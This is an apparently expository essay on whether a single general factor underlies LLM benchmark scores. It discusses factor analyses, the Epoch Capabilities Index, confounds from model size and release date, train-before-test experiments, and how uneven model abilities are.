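Models that do well on one benchmark might do well on others because the benchmarks are similar. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* partly checks this by giving ten models three tests that psychologists designed for people. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, the test-taker completes a grid of patterns. In the spatial working memory test, they look for tokens hidden in boxes and try not to reopen boxes that must be empty. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, they work out a sorting rule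 that changes without warning. The researchers made text and image versions of each test, and showed the models their earlier moves because LLMs keep no memory between turns.

The models' average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on eleven standard benchmarks. The general factor seems to extend well beyond exam questions and programming.

The image version of Raven's test was an exception, correlating at only 0.09 with the benchmark average. The open model Qwen3-VL solved 49% of the image puzzles, compared with 40% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for GPT-5, although both are stronger overall. With only ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, but even 0.7 is below the average correlation between ordinary benchmarks. Scores on the image puzzles did correlate at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another test of abstract patterns, though only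 six models had taken both.

This may point to a group factor for visual reasoning. The two factor analyses of Artificial Analysis data could not have found one, because neither included a benchmark with images. Zhu left out the only image benchmark available because requiring scores on it would have cut the sample from 96 to at most 66.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Most models have never taken most benchmarks, which makes it hard to compare them. The research group Epoch AI addresses this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives every model a single number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. It treats a whole benchmark much as item response theory treats a single question:

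score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which corresponds to a question's discrimination. A computer starts with every C and D at zero and every α at 1, then adjusts them to fit the predicted scores to the real ones as closely as possible, with a small penalty for extreme values.

Only the difference between C and D matters, so the scale needs a fixed point. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of resolving ambiguous sentences, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The formula predicts that they would score 83% and 93% on WinoGrande, a small difference. The difference would be much larger on a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 3, where they would score 6% and 61%.

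Two models can be compared even if they have no benchmark in common. If one was tested only on easy benchmarks and the other only on hard ones, the scores of models tested on both kinds show how much harder the hard ones are. This puts all the models and benchmarks on one scale. Ho and colleagues linked 179 models and 38 benchmarks with 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the number they would have had if every model had been tested on every benchmark.

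The method assumes that one number can describe a model, so the index's existence is not evidence for that assumption. Ho and colleagues say the assumption is false, but adopted it for simplicity. The match between the method's predictions and real scores is better evidence. On average, the predictions explained 71% of the variance for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40.

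Some of the prediction errors form a pattern. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing software bugs. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted, while Google's Gemini models did better.

The index also depends on which benchmarks people happen to have made. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the models' answers would not change.

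### "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, published in late 2025, applied principal component analysis to the same collection of scores to see what the index leaves out. The largest component explained about half of the variance and had positive weights on all the benchmarks. The second component was barely larger than expected from random data. It had positive weights on agent tasks, such as operating a computer or doing simulated office work, and negative weights on understanding videos, judging the physics of a scene and solving the hardest tier of FrontierMath problems.

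The analyst, Greg Burnham, had no good name for this combination until a colleague recognised it as a description of Claude. The five highest-scoring models on the component were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini both scored low, which shows that the component reflects a model's mix of strengths rather than its overall ability.

Burnham thought Anthropic had probably made Claude this way deliberately. The component is weak statistical evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the errors Ho and colleagues found in their predictions. However, the two analyses share most of their data. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so newer Claude models may have different strengths and weaknesses.

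### Why the studies find different numbers of factors

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance in largest dimension | Dimensions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% (factor) | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% (factor) | 1 general, 1 group |
| Epoch AI | those with 8 or more scores | up to 39 | about 50% (component) | 1, perhaps 2 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% (factor) | 1 |
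| Krumdick and colleagues | 65 | 163 | almost 70% (factor) | 1 to 3 |
| Zhu | 96 entries | 12 | 79% (component) | 1 |

The percentages are less comparable than they look. Burnell and colleagues used a method that divides the shared variance among correlated factors, so their 33% is not the size of a general factor. Components also include variance specific to individual tests, but this matters less when there are many highly correlated tests. In Zhu's data, a single factor would account for about 77% of the variance, only two percentage points less than the component.

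The choice of tests matters more. A group factor can appear only if at least two or three tests share it. Burnell and colleagues found a language modelling factor because HELM included several text-prediction tests, which the 2026 batteries don't have. Epoch AI's data included images, video and computer use, and its largest component was smaller.

The choice of models matters because correlations depend on how much the models differ in general ability. Suppose general ability accounts for 78% of the variance in each of two tests, so that they correlate at 0.78. If the models' abilities were half as spread out, the same two tests would correlate at 0.47, about the usual figure for people. Samples of LLMs tend to be very spread out. Models in the 2023 study ranged from 0.4 billion to 530 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training.

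Near-copies are also a problem. Many of the 4,000 models in Hardy and colleagues' study are adaptations of a few originals, which makes the results look more precise than they are and biases them towards the most popular model families. Zhu's 96 entries include some models more than once, at different settings for how long they reason, and keeping one entry per model left 89.

Researchers also handle missing scores differently. Epoch AI filled each gap with an average from the five most similar models, which builds some of the expected pattern into the data. Zhu left the gaps unfilled and therefore had to drop most of the 421 entries that had enough scores to enter the study. Krumdick and colleagues avoided the problem by running every test themselves.

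Finally, studies use different rules to decide how many factors are real. Parallel analysis, a common rule, keeps a factor only if it is larger than random data would produce. It can miss small factors when one factor is very large. Each of Zhu's twelve benchmarks contributes one unit of variance, and the largest component accounted for 9.53 of the 12 units. To pass the test, the next component needed 1.57 of the remaining 2.47 units, or nearly two-thirds, but it had 0.91. Looser rules find more factors. Zhu cites work by Maimon and colleagues that found eight in 60 models and 44 benchmarks.

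Prediction is a more practical test of whether one number is enough. Zhu hid each work benchmark in turn and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small but larger than chance would explain, and a similar one appeared for most of the academic benchmarks. Three factors predicted better than the average with linear methods, which were the most accurate, but worse with methods that use decision trees.

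Krumdick and colleagues also made better predictions with several abilities than with one. Their method estimates a general ability and several narrower ones for each model. It could predict a model's scores on 112 other tasks from its answers to 16 well-chosen questions, with an average error of less than 7 percentage points.

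## Does the common factor reflect ability, or size, release date and training choices?

AI models differ from one another in ways that people don't. Some have more than a thousand times as many parameters as others, some are years newer, and developers choose what to train each one on. Any of these differences could make scores on many tests rise and fall together.

The common factor may reflect ability even if it also tracks size, release date or training choices. A larger model may do better at everything because its size gives it more general ability, or because size improves many separate abilities at once. Researchers can fairly easily measure how much of the correlation between tests is associated with size or release date, but finding out why is much harder.

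### Size

Ilić and Gignac compared general factor scores with parameter counts for 577 models. The two correlated at 0.54, which means they shared about 29% of their variance. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly beyond that.

Ryan Kearns went further in the thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* and built model size into the factor analysis. Kearns used the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of problems on which earlier models had failed to beat the average human rater. The subtasks include detecting sarcasm and keeping track of objects as they change places.

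Scores on the subtasks had an average correlation of 0.64. Kearns then predicted each subtask's scores from model size and correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores. The average correlation fell to 0.48, so most of it remained after accounting for model size.

A short calculation shows why size could not have explained it all. If size were the only thing that two subtasks had in common, their correlation would be the product of their separate correlations with size. To produce a correlation of 0.64, size would have to account for 64% of the variance in each. It actually accounted for between 12% and 52%, depending on the subtask. When size accounts for a share R² of the variance in both subtasks, the correlation that remains is

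(r − R²) / (1 − R²)

With r at 0.64 and R² at 0.32, halfway between the two extremes, this gives 0.47, about what Kearns found.

Kearns nevertheless concluded that the general factor is an illusion, a stand-in for size. The argument rests on a new model, the structured capabilities model, which differs from ordinary factor analysis in two ways. First, it predicts each ability partly from the logarithm of the parameter count. Second, it relates ability to scores by an S-shaped curve, as item response theory does, instead of a straight line. Kearns achieved this by converting the scores before the analysis. Apart from some constants, the conversion is

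log((score − g) / (1 − score))

where g is the score that a model would get by guessing. The conversion stretches the scale near its ends. If g is zero, a rise from 50% to 55% adds 0.20 to the converted score, while a rise from 90% to 95% adds 0.75.

In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the subtasks shared. In the structured capabilities model, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. But Kearns also ran an analysis that converted the scores and left size out:

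| Analysis | Scores converted | Size included | Largest factors, as shares of the shared variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary factor analysis | no | no | 72%, 16% |
| Converted scores only | yes | no | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Structured capabilities model | yes | yes | 41%, 36%, 14% |

The dominant factor had already broken up before size entered the analysis, so controlling for size cannot be the reason.

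The dominant factor was also only moderately related to size, which accounted for 47% of its variance, compared with 38%, 55% and 42% for the three factors that replaced it. If a link with size makes a factor illusory, the objection applies about as much to the three replacements as to the dominant factor. And because Kearns allowed the three factors to correlate, a general factor could still lie behind them, as one could behind the three factors in the 2023 study.

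Kearns's prediction test gives another reason to doubt that the general factor is just size. For each subtask, Kearns used the weaker 80% of models to learn how scores related to size or to scores on the other subtasks, then predicted the scores of the strongest 20%. Size alone gave the worst predictions on all 19 subtasks, with an average squared error of 3.56. Principal components of the other subtasks' scores reduced the error to 1.47, and the structured capabilities model reduced it to 1.16, though the difference between these two could easily be chance (p = 0.64). A model's scores on other subtasks therefore provide information about its performance that its size doesn't.

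### Release date

Newer models tend to be better at everything, so pooling several years of releases should make test scores correlate. In Krakauer's data, release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance on each of five benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition problems), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science).

Krakauer removed the trend by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysing how far each model was above or below it. Among the 19 models with scores on all five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive and averaged 0.71, so models that did well for their time on one benchmark usually did well for their time on the others.

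A straight line removes only steady progress, so some effect of time may remain. Nineteen models is also a small sample. Still, a large common factor is left, as it was in the result for size.

### Has the factor weakened since reasoning models arrived?

The "rise and fall" in Krakauer's title refers to a change over time. In Krakauer's account, the general factor was strongest when every company was building larger models by much the same recipe, and weakened as companies specialised and began to train reasoning models. The main evidence comes from dividing the models into four periods and analysing four benchmarks in each:

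| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last row covers the reasoning models, and there are only four. Even if the true correlation between two benchmarks were 0.8, a sample of four could easily give a correlation anywhere from about −0.7 to nearly 1.

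Krakauer also reports a second component of 1.88 in the last period, above the traditional cutoff of 1 for a real dimension. This figure is too high, because four benchmarks have four units of variance in total, and if the first component takes 64%, only 1.44 units are left for all the others. The published figures seem to be inflated by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of models, and correcting for this gives 1.41. That is still above 1, but it means little because four models can differ along at most three dimensions, so the components with any variance must average at least 1.33. Krakauer accepts that four models can't confirm a second dimension.

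A comparison with more data uses all five benchmarks and seven models from each of the two middle periods. The first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77%. Krakauer thinks this decline is real, because general progress can't make models released within a few months of one another differ much. However, reasoning models can't have caused the decline, because both periods came before them. The average score also rose from 59% to 80%. As models approach the top of a test, their scores bunch together, which can lower correlations even if the relationship between their abilities hasn't changed.

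The factor seems to persist in later results. In Zhu's analysis of July 2026 data, which covered 96 entries and much harder tests, the first component explained 79% of the variance. The tests and models differ too much from Krakauer's to show whether the factor has grown or shrunk since 2024.

### Trade-offs that come from the arithmetic

Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the scores and correlated what remained. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer takes this as a sign of trade-offs that the general factor had hidden, in which models get better at knowledge but worse at programming, or better at hard reasoning but worse at routine arithmetic.

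But subtracting a component like this one produces negative correlations almost automatically. The five benchmarks had nearly equal weights, from 0.44 to 0.46, so removing the component is much the same as putting the five scores on a common scale and subtracting each model's own average. Each model's remaining scores add up to zero, so a model that is above its own average on one test must be below it on at least one other.

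The size of the effect follows from this. Suppose the five remainders each have variance v, and pairs of them have an average covariance of c. The variance of their sum is 5v + 20c, because there are ten pairs and each counts twice. But the sum is zero for every model, so its variance is also zero, and

c = −v/4

The correlations must therefore average about −0.25, even if the models' particular strengths and weaknesses are unrelated. Krakauer's −0.24 is what we would expect without any trade-offs.

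The arithmetic doesn't determine which pairs of tests are exceptions. After the subtraction, MATH and GPQA Diamond correlated at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53. These correlations may reflect two small group factors, one for hard reasoning and one for carrying out routine steps. But they come from the 10% of the variance that the first component didn't explain, and they weren't very stable. The one between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from 0.92 in one of the middle periods to 0.13 in the next.

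If getting better at one thing made models worse at another, that trade-off should appear in the original scores. After the subtraction, GSM8K and GPQA Diamond had the most negative correlation of any pair, at −0.80. With only the time trend removed, they correlated at +0.47, meaning that models good at school arithmetic were usually good at graduate science too.

### Which models, and which tests?

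The ADeLe Team, which has a rival method for measuring AI abilities, argues that factor analysis needs a stable population and a diverse set of tests. Psychologists have both, after decades of work on the tests, but the population of AI models changes with every generation.

An ability that all the models in a sample have equally, or that none of them has, can't appear as a factor, just as colour vision can't appear as one in a sample of people with normal sight. If half the models of one generation can interpret images, image tests will probably form a factor of their own. If all the models of the next generation can interpret images equally well, that factor will disappear, although no model has lost the ability.

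Many models in a sample are also adaptations of the same few originals. Ilić and Gignac repeated their analysis on samples of 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models, removing more near-copies each time, and got very similar results. Near-copies could have affected the results of Kearns's thesis more, because Kearns dropped only models with missing results.

Removing near-copies doesn't make the remaining models independent. Krakauer suggests that the overlap in their training text could produce the correlations. If every model learned equally from the shared text, that text couldn't explain why some do better than others, but differences in the amount or quality of each model's training text could.

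Kearns also raises the problem that companies may release only the models that do well in their own tests. This could make the correlations look stronger or weaker than they are. For example, if a company released any model that was excellent at either mathematics or programming and shelved the rest, the two skills would look less closely related among its released models than among all the models it built.

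Without diverse tests, a large component may be a poor guide to ability even in the field the tests cover. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) studied cybersecurity benchmarks and found that the first component accounted for 95% of the variance. Yet two benchmarks for scoring the severity of software vulnerabilities ranked the same ten models differently. Kendall's τ between the rankings was 0.29, which means they agreed on the order of about 65% of pairs of models, while a τ of 0 would mean they agreed on half. For benchmarks on identifying attackers, τ was only 0.24. The benchmarks had different rules for extracting and marking answers, so some of the disagreement probably had nothing to do with ability.

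### Deep and contingent worlds

Epoch AI's Greg Burnham describes two scenarios in which a large common factor could remain after allowing for model size, release date and which models were included.

In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving one doesn't improve the others. Models get better at all of them only because customers want them all and developers work on each one.

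Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. Imagine that each company in the contingent world spreads its budget evenly over every skill. A model's score on any test is then

score = loading × budget + a part specific to that test

This is Spearman's equation with each company's spending in place of ability. A factor analysis would find a strong general factor, but that factor would measure spending.

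AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early LLMs learned only to predict the next token in ordinary web text, yet they beat systems that specialists had built for particular language tasks.

Burnham takes "Claudiness", the small second component in Epoch AI's data, as slight evidence for the contingent world. If there were only one ability to improve, it is hard to see how Anthropic could have made models that excel as software agents but not at advanced mathematics. But some specialisation would still be possible in a mostly deep world.

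Burnham finds companies' spending more persuasive. AI companies invest heavily in specialised training data, including simulated workplaces where models can practise a particular industry's tasks. This spending would be strange if practising any one task improved performance on all the others. It isn't conclusive evidence either, because a company might pay for direct practice at valuable tasks even if that practice also improved performance on many others.

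Leaderboards give companies another reason to improve many scores separately. *Leaderboard Incentives* models competition between developers as a mathematical game and proves that, under current benchmarks, the game has no Nash equilibrium. This means that at least one developer could always do better by changing only its own strategy. Developers can keep finding new ways to improve their rank, whether or not their models become more capable in general.

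An experiment on transfer would distinguish the deep world from the contingent world better than more benchmark scores would. Researchers could take two copies of a model and train one on mathematics by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. They would then compare the copies on law, translation and customer service. The trained copy should improve at all of these in the deep world, but only at mathematics and tasks that use the same skills in the contingent world. Burnham notes that reinforcement learning could transfer very well even while companies pay for specialised data.

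### Giving every model the same preparation

Another approach is to remove differences in preparation and see what happens to the factor. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) did this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, using 61 open models and 24 benchmarks that ranged from grammar and common sense to mathematics and medicine. For each benchmark, they trained every model on the same practice questions and then tested it on different ones. They trained 1,464 versions, one for each combination of model and benchmark.

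Before the extra training, the average τ between rankings on different benchmarks was 0.52, which means that two rankings put about 76% of pairs of models in the same order. Afterwards the average was 0.76, or 88% of pairs. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Between the two mathematics benchmarks, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84. For NQ-Open, a benchmark of factual questions, τ with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

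The common factor also grew, with the first component accounting for 86% of the variance after the training. An earlier version of the study by Zhang and colleagues (2025), which used slightly different training settings, reports 69% before the training and 85% after. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the smaller components in ordinary benchmark data partly reflect how much each model had already been trained on particular kinds of task.

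The general factor became stronger when the models were equally prepared. This counts against one version of the contingent world, in which some models did better at everything because their developers had prepared them better for every test. If that were true, equal preparation should have weakened the factor. Uneven preparation had apparently been hiding part of it.

The experiment does not show what the factor is. In the 2025 version, the first component correlated with the amount of computing used in a model's initial training, both before and after the practice. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and some dated back to GPT-2, so scale was bound to matter a great deal. Within the Qwen family, whose members differ mainly in size and generation, the first component accounted for 93% of the variance. Long initial training might produce one general ability, or it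 might improve thousands of separate skills together, as in Thomson's model of many small elements. The models were also much smaller than today's leading ones, and most of the tests were multiple-choice.

The study trained each version of a model for one benchmark and then tested it on that same benchmark, so the results don't show whether training transfers between subjects, such as from mathematics to medicine.

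The tests may have measured familiarity as much as knowledge. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar result without a set of practice questions. After models received one example and practised on the test questions themselves by reinforcement learning, their rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, agreed more closely. Some of the earlier disagreement probably came from differences in how familiar the models were with each kind of question.

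### Intelligence or achievement?

Psychologists distinguish intelligence, which helps people with unfamiliar problems, from achievement, which is what people have already learned to do. A general factor could reflect either. Spearman found one in schoolboys' examination marks, which measure achievement.

Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" to leave open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement. Gignac and a co-author had argued elsewhere that LLMs may show artificial achievement and not true intelligence, since an intelligence test has to be new to whoever takes it. The available tests couldn't settle the question. Of the three that Ilić and Gignac had classed as fluid reasoning, two consisted of mathematics questions, and none used the abstract patterns that psychologists prefer for measuring it.

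They also discuss a challenge that the psychologist Douglas Detterman set in 2011, after IBM's Watson beat two champions at the quiz show Jeopardy!. Detterman proposed giving computers a new set of IQ tests written by experts on human intelligence. In an easier version, programmers could add data and methods to suit the tests. In the harder version, the computer would have to organise its own information, and only passing this version would count as intelligence. Ilić and Gignac think modern LLMs have partly met the harder challenge, because developers know they shouldn't train models on the benchmarks. But they add that LLMs often fail to apply what they have learned to new cases, and make mistakes that even people of low ability would avoid.

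Ordinary benchmark scores mix what a model can learn with what it happens to have practised, like the marks of pupils who have followed different syllabuses. If every model first trains on the same practice questions, the scores depend more on how well each one learns. Zhang and colleagues call this a model's potential, and it is somewhat closer to intelligence than an ordinary score is. But the models still start the practice questions with very different amounts of earlier learning.

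A more direct test would use a task unlike anything in a model's training. Burnham suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether scores on it correlate with the general factor. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual. Burnham also suspects that benchmarks on which the best models do badly attract more attention, which would bias the choice of benchmark towards those that don't fit the general pattern.

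## How uneven are AI systems' abilities, and why?

Correlations between benchmarks compare models with one another. To tell whether a single model is about equally good at everything, researchers have to compare its performance on different tasks, usually with people as the reference. By that standard, AI systems are jagged, meaning their performance varies greatly across tasks that people find about equally hard.

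*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) traces the observation that AI abilities are uneven to 1988, when the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that high-level reasoning took relatively little computation and basic perception took far more. In 2020, GPT-3 handled complex language tasks but was unreliable at simple arithmetic. The word "jagged" comes from a 2023 field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who studied consultants working with AI. The AI improved the consultants' work on some tasks and made it worse on others, and how hard a task seemed to people didn't predict which. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy applied the word to the models themselves, in the phrase "jagged intelligence".

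The term now covers at least three patterns. A model can be strong in mathematics and weak in vision. It can do well on one scientific question and poorly on another that looks similar. It can also answer a question correctly and then get it wrong when somebody rewords it or asks it again.

### Ten broad abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) give the best-known profile of a model's broad abilities in *A Definition of AGI*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure progress towards it, they took ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, listed tasks for each, and made each ability worth 10 points out of 100.

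| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) gives GPT-5's total as 58, a figure from a different version of the paper.

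GPT-5 scored full marks for reading, writing and mathematics, but none for storing new memories. The memory tasks include recalling yesterday's grocery list and the plot of a film from last weekend. Its score for memory retrieval combines 4 points out of 6 for producing ideas and words quickly with 0 out of 4 for avoiding made-up facts. In vision, GPT-5 earned half the marks for perception and none for visual reasoning, such as working out which flat shape folds into a cube.

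These scores are rough. Hendrycks and colleagues expect people to mark the tasks by hand and accept that different markers may disagree. The ten abilities also overlap. Several tests of speed and working memory use pictures or sounds, so poor vision lowers three of the scores.

The profile dates from October 2025, and in August 2026 the website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) profiled some newer models, though on a different set of eight abilities. They had two LLMs rate how much each of 19,535 benchmark questions demanded of each ability. They then used the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate the ability levels of six models from Google and OpenAI, the newest being Gemini 3.1 Pro.

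All six profiles had much the same shape. On a logarithmic scale, the models averaged 5.6 for factual knowledge, 4.0 for language and 0.3 for object permanence (keeping track of things that are out of sight). Gemini 3.1 Pro stood out mainly in planning, where it scored 4.3 and the next best model scored 2.4.

The numbers 5.6 and 0.3 have no common unit, because Prunty and colleagues defined the levels of difficulty separately for each ability. Raw accuracy differed much less. The models correctly answered 46% of the questions that needed object permanence and 59% of all questions.

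### Unevenness among similar tasks

In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) looked for unevenness within one kind of task. They asked models 155 open-ended scientific questions, such as how to detect a new fundamental force. The score was the number of ideas a model produced before it repeated itself or stopped making sense.

Scores on this test correlated at 0.76 with scores on a similar test of general creativity, which is about the usual correlation between two ordinary benchmarks. But each model had its own strong and weak subjects. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well in condensed matter physics and less well in nanoscience, while the best version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was strongest in neuroscience and weaker in fundamental physics.

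The stronger models also varied more from question to question, which Mathur and colleagues count as another form of jaggedness. Some of this is probably because the test has a minimum score of zero but no maximum, so a model that averages two ideas per question has much less room to vary than one that averages thirty.

### Easy questions that models get wrong

The best evidence for the third pattern is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), a benchmark from Google researchers. They tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and each model tried them repeatedly.

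The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related questions. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with these questions than with text. Kelly and colleagues contrast these failures with AI's recent successes in mathematics, such as formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion.

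Requiring consistency lowers any score that isn't perfect. A model with a 97% chance of success on every try would get four in a row right 89% of the time, and sixteen in a row 61% of the time. The fall to 86% therefore doesn't show that rewording a question makes the models less accurate. Each of the top five models gave at least one correct answer in every family, so their mistakes were mostly on tasks they could sometimes do.

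How Kelly and colleagues chose the questions also affects the results. They started each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to agree that failing it would look absurd for such a capable system. They left out easy questions that all five models always got right, so the exam overstates how often models fail at easy questions in general, and the scores don't show by how much.

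The filter also let in many questions that the models could nearly always answer. Five models tried each question four times, for a total of 20 tries. If each try had a 3% chance of failing, 46% of questions would have had at least one error and qualified by chance alone. This helps explain why the best models could score about 97% on questions chosen because models had failed them.

The 73% figure needs similar caution because Kelly and colleagues based their categories on failures that people shared on social media. The mix of questions therefore partly reflects which mistakes people found striking.

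### What training covers and what it rewards

One explanation for jaggedness is that models are good at whatever their training data covers well. GPT-5's profile fits this, since its best scores are in knowledge, language and mathematics, which people have written a great deal about. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues described earlier is stronger evidence. When every model practised for each test in the same way, rankings on different tests agreed more, so some of the differences between models' profiles came from uneven preparation. However, the experiment did not compare models with people.

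Reinforcement learning may also make AI systems' abilities more uneven. Karpathy (2025), in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, describes a major new stage of training in which models practise on tasks whose answers a program can check. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Karpathy gives mathematics and code puzzles as examples and says that models learn to break problems into intermediate steps. Tact and taste are harder to check with a program, so this training should improve some abilities much faster than others.

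The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the largest gain was in on-the-spot reasoning (7 points), followed by mathematics (6). But auditory processing also rose by 6, because GPT-4 couldn't process sound. OpenAI also changed much else between the two models. Morris and colleagues say only that reinforcement learning may increase jaggedness, and suggest that developers measure its effect during training.

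Whether answers can be checked doesn't fully explain the unevenness either. A program can check a count of shapes in a picture as easily as it can check a sum, yet models are still bad at counting shapes.

### Weak perception and missing memory

*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) shows how bad AI systems can be at visual puzzles. It has 85 puzzles of 17 kinds, such as counting regions or tangled loops. Three people averaged 96%. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, solved nine puzzles, or 11%, and Claude Fable 5 solved three.

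AI systems' visual abilities are also uneven. *HumanSightBench* (2026) divides vision into 21 abilities. GPT-6 Astra came first outright in 11 of them but scored below Qwen-3.8-Max in colour perception, and no model correctly answered any of a set of questions making up more than half of the counting test. So leading models can get nearly everything right on Humanity's First Exam, which has many visual questions, but fail most of the puzzles in *An Exam for Active Observers*.

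Weak perception can cause failures in work that people don't think of as visual. Hendrycks and colleagues note that it limits AI agents in complex digital environments, where an agent may have to navigate a screen. But weak perception doesn't fully explain jaggedness, because it leaves open why models that can help with famous mathematical problems can't count loops.

The lack of long-term memory is easier to explain. An LLM's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it doesn't permanently learn from what it reads afterwards. It can solve a very hard problem if the prompt contains everything it needs, but may still struggle with a job that depends on weeks of experience with the same colleagues and files.

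Developers work around models' lack of lasting memory by giving them very long prompts or tools for searching documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they are expensive, fail on tasks that take weeks, and make models look more general than they are. A user may not care whether a model remembers something or looks it up if the result is right. Giving a model lasting memory and seeing which of its other scores rise would be a good test of how much memory matters.

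### A game with a known solution

These causes are hard to separate in an LLM because nobody knows exactly which intermediate steps a task requires or whether the model carries them out. Tsiokos (2026) avoided this problem in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* by training small networks on an artificial game with a known solution.

The game has two layers. In the lower layer, the network sees a board on which four weights sit in five slots, and adding up the weights in each slot gives five sums. The upper layer uses only the sum for slot 1. Measured in twelfths, a sum of 12 or less makes the board "low", 24 or more makes it "high", and anything in between makes it "neutral". A high board turns a hidden switch on, a low board turns it off, and a neutral board leaves it as it was. The switch then sets the chances for the next board:

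| Switch | Low | Neutral | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| On | 25% | 25% | 50% |

The network has to predict these chances, so it needs to read slot 1 and remember the position of the switch.

Tsiokos trained networks of about 40,000 parameters on the predictions but not the sums. Their average error was at most 0.0003 bits, compared with 0.0135 for a predictor that knew only the current board. Tsiokos then tested them on sequences in which up to eight neutral boards followed a high or low one. In the worst cases, the predictions were off by about 25 percentage points, the error a network would make if it had the switch the wrong way round. Such sequences hardly affect the average because they are rare. The chance of eight neutral boards in a row is 1 in 65,536.

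Adding long neutral runs to the training seemed to help, but none of the nine networks trained this way met all of Tsiokos's criteria. When tested on all 24,435 possible boards, three of them got the category wrong on a combined 473 boards. Of these errors, 92% were on boards with a slot 1 sum right beside a cutoff (11 to 13 or 23 to 25), though fewer than 4% of all boards have such sums.

Tsiokos tested what the first networks had learned about the lower layer by fitting a simple classifier, called a probe, to their internal states. The probe could read the slot 1 sum for 97% to 98% of boards. For the other four slots, its accuracy fell from 24–37% to 5–10% as the networks trained. In a different version of the game that used all five slots, all five sums became readable. The networks apparently learned only the parts of the lower layer that were necessary for their predictions.

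Tsiokos then changed one thing at a time while keeping the game the same. Each cell below gives the number of misread boards for three networks that started from different random settings.

| Change | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Train on the exact chances instead of one sampled outcome | 58, 328, 87 | 2, 1, 149 |
| Feed the sums that a network computes into its own prediction | 331, 725, 637 | 117, 43, 39 |
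| Supply exact sums with a separate input for each value, instead of as a number | 317, 121, 10 | 0, 0, 2 |

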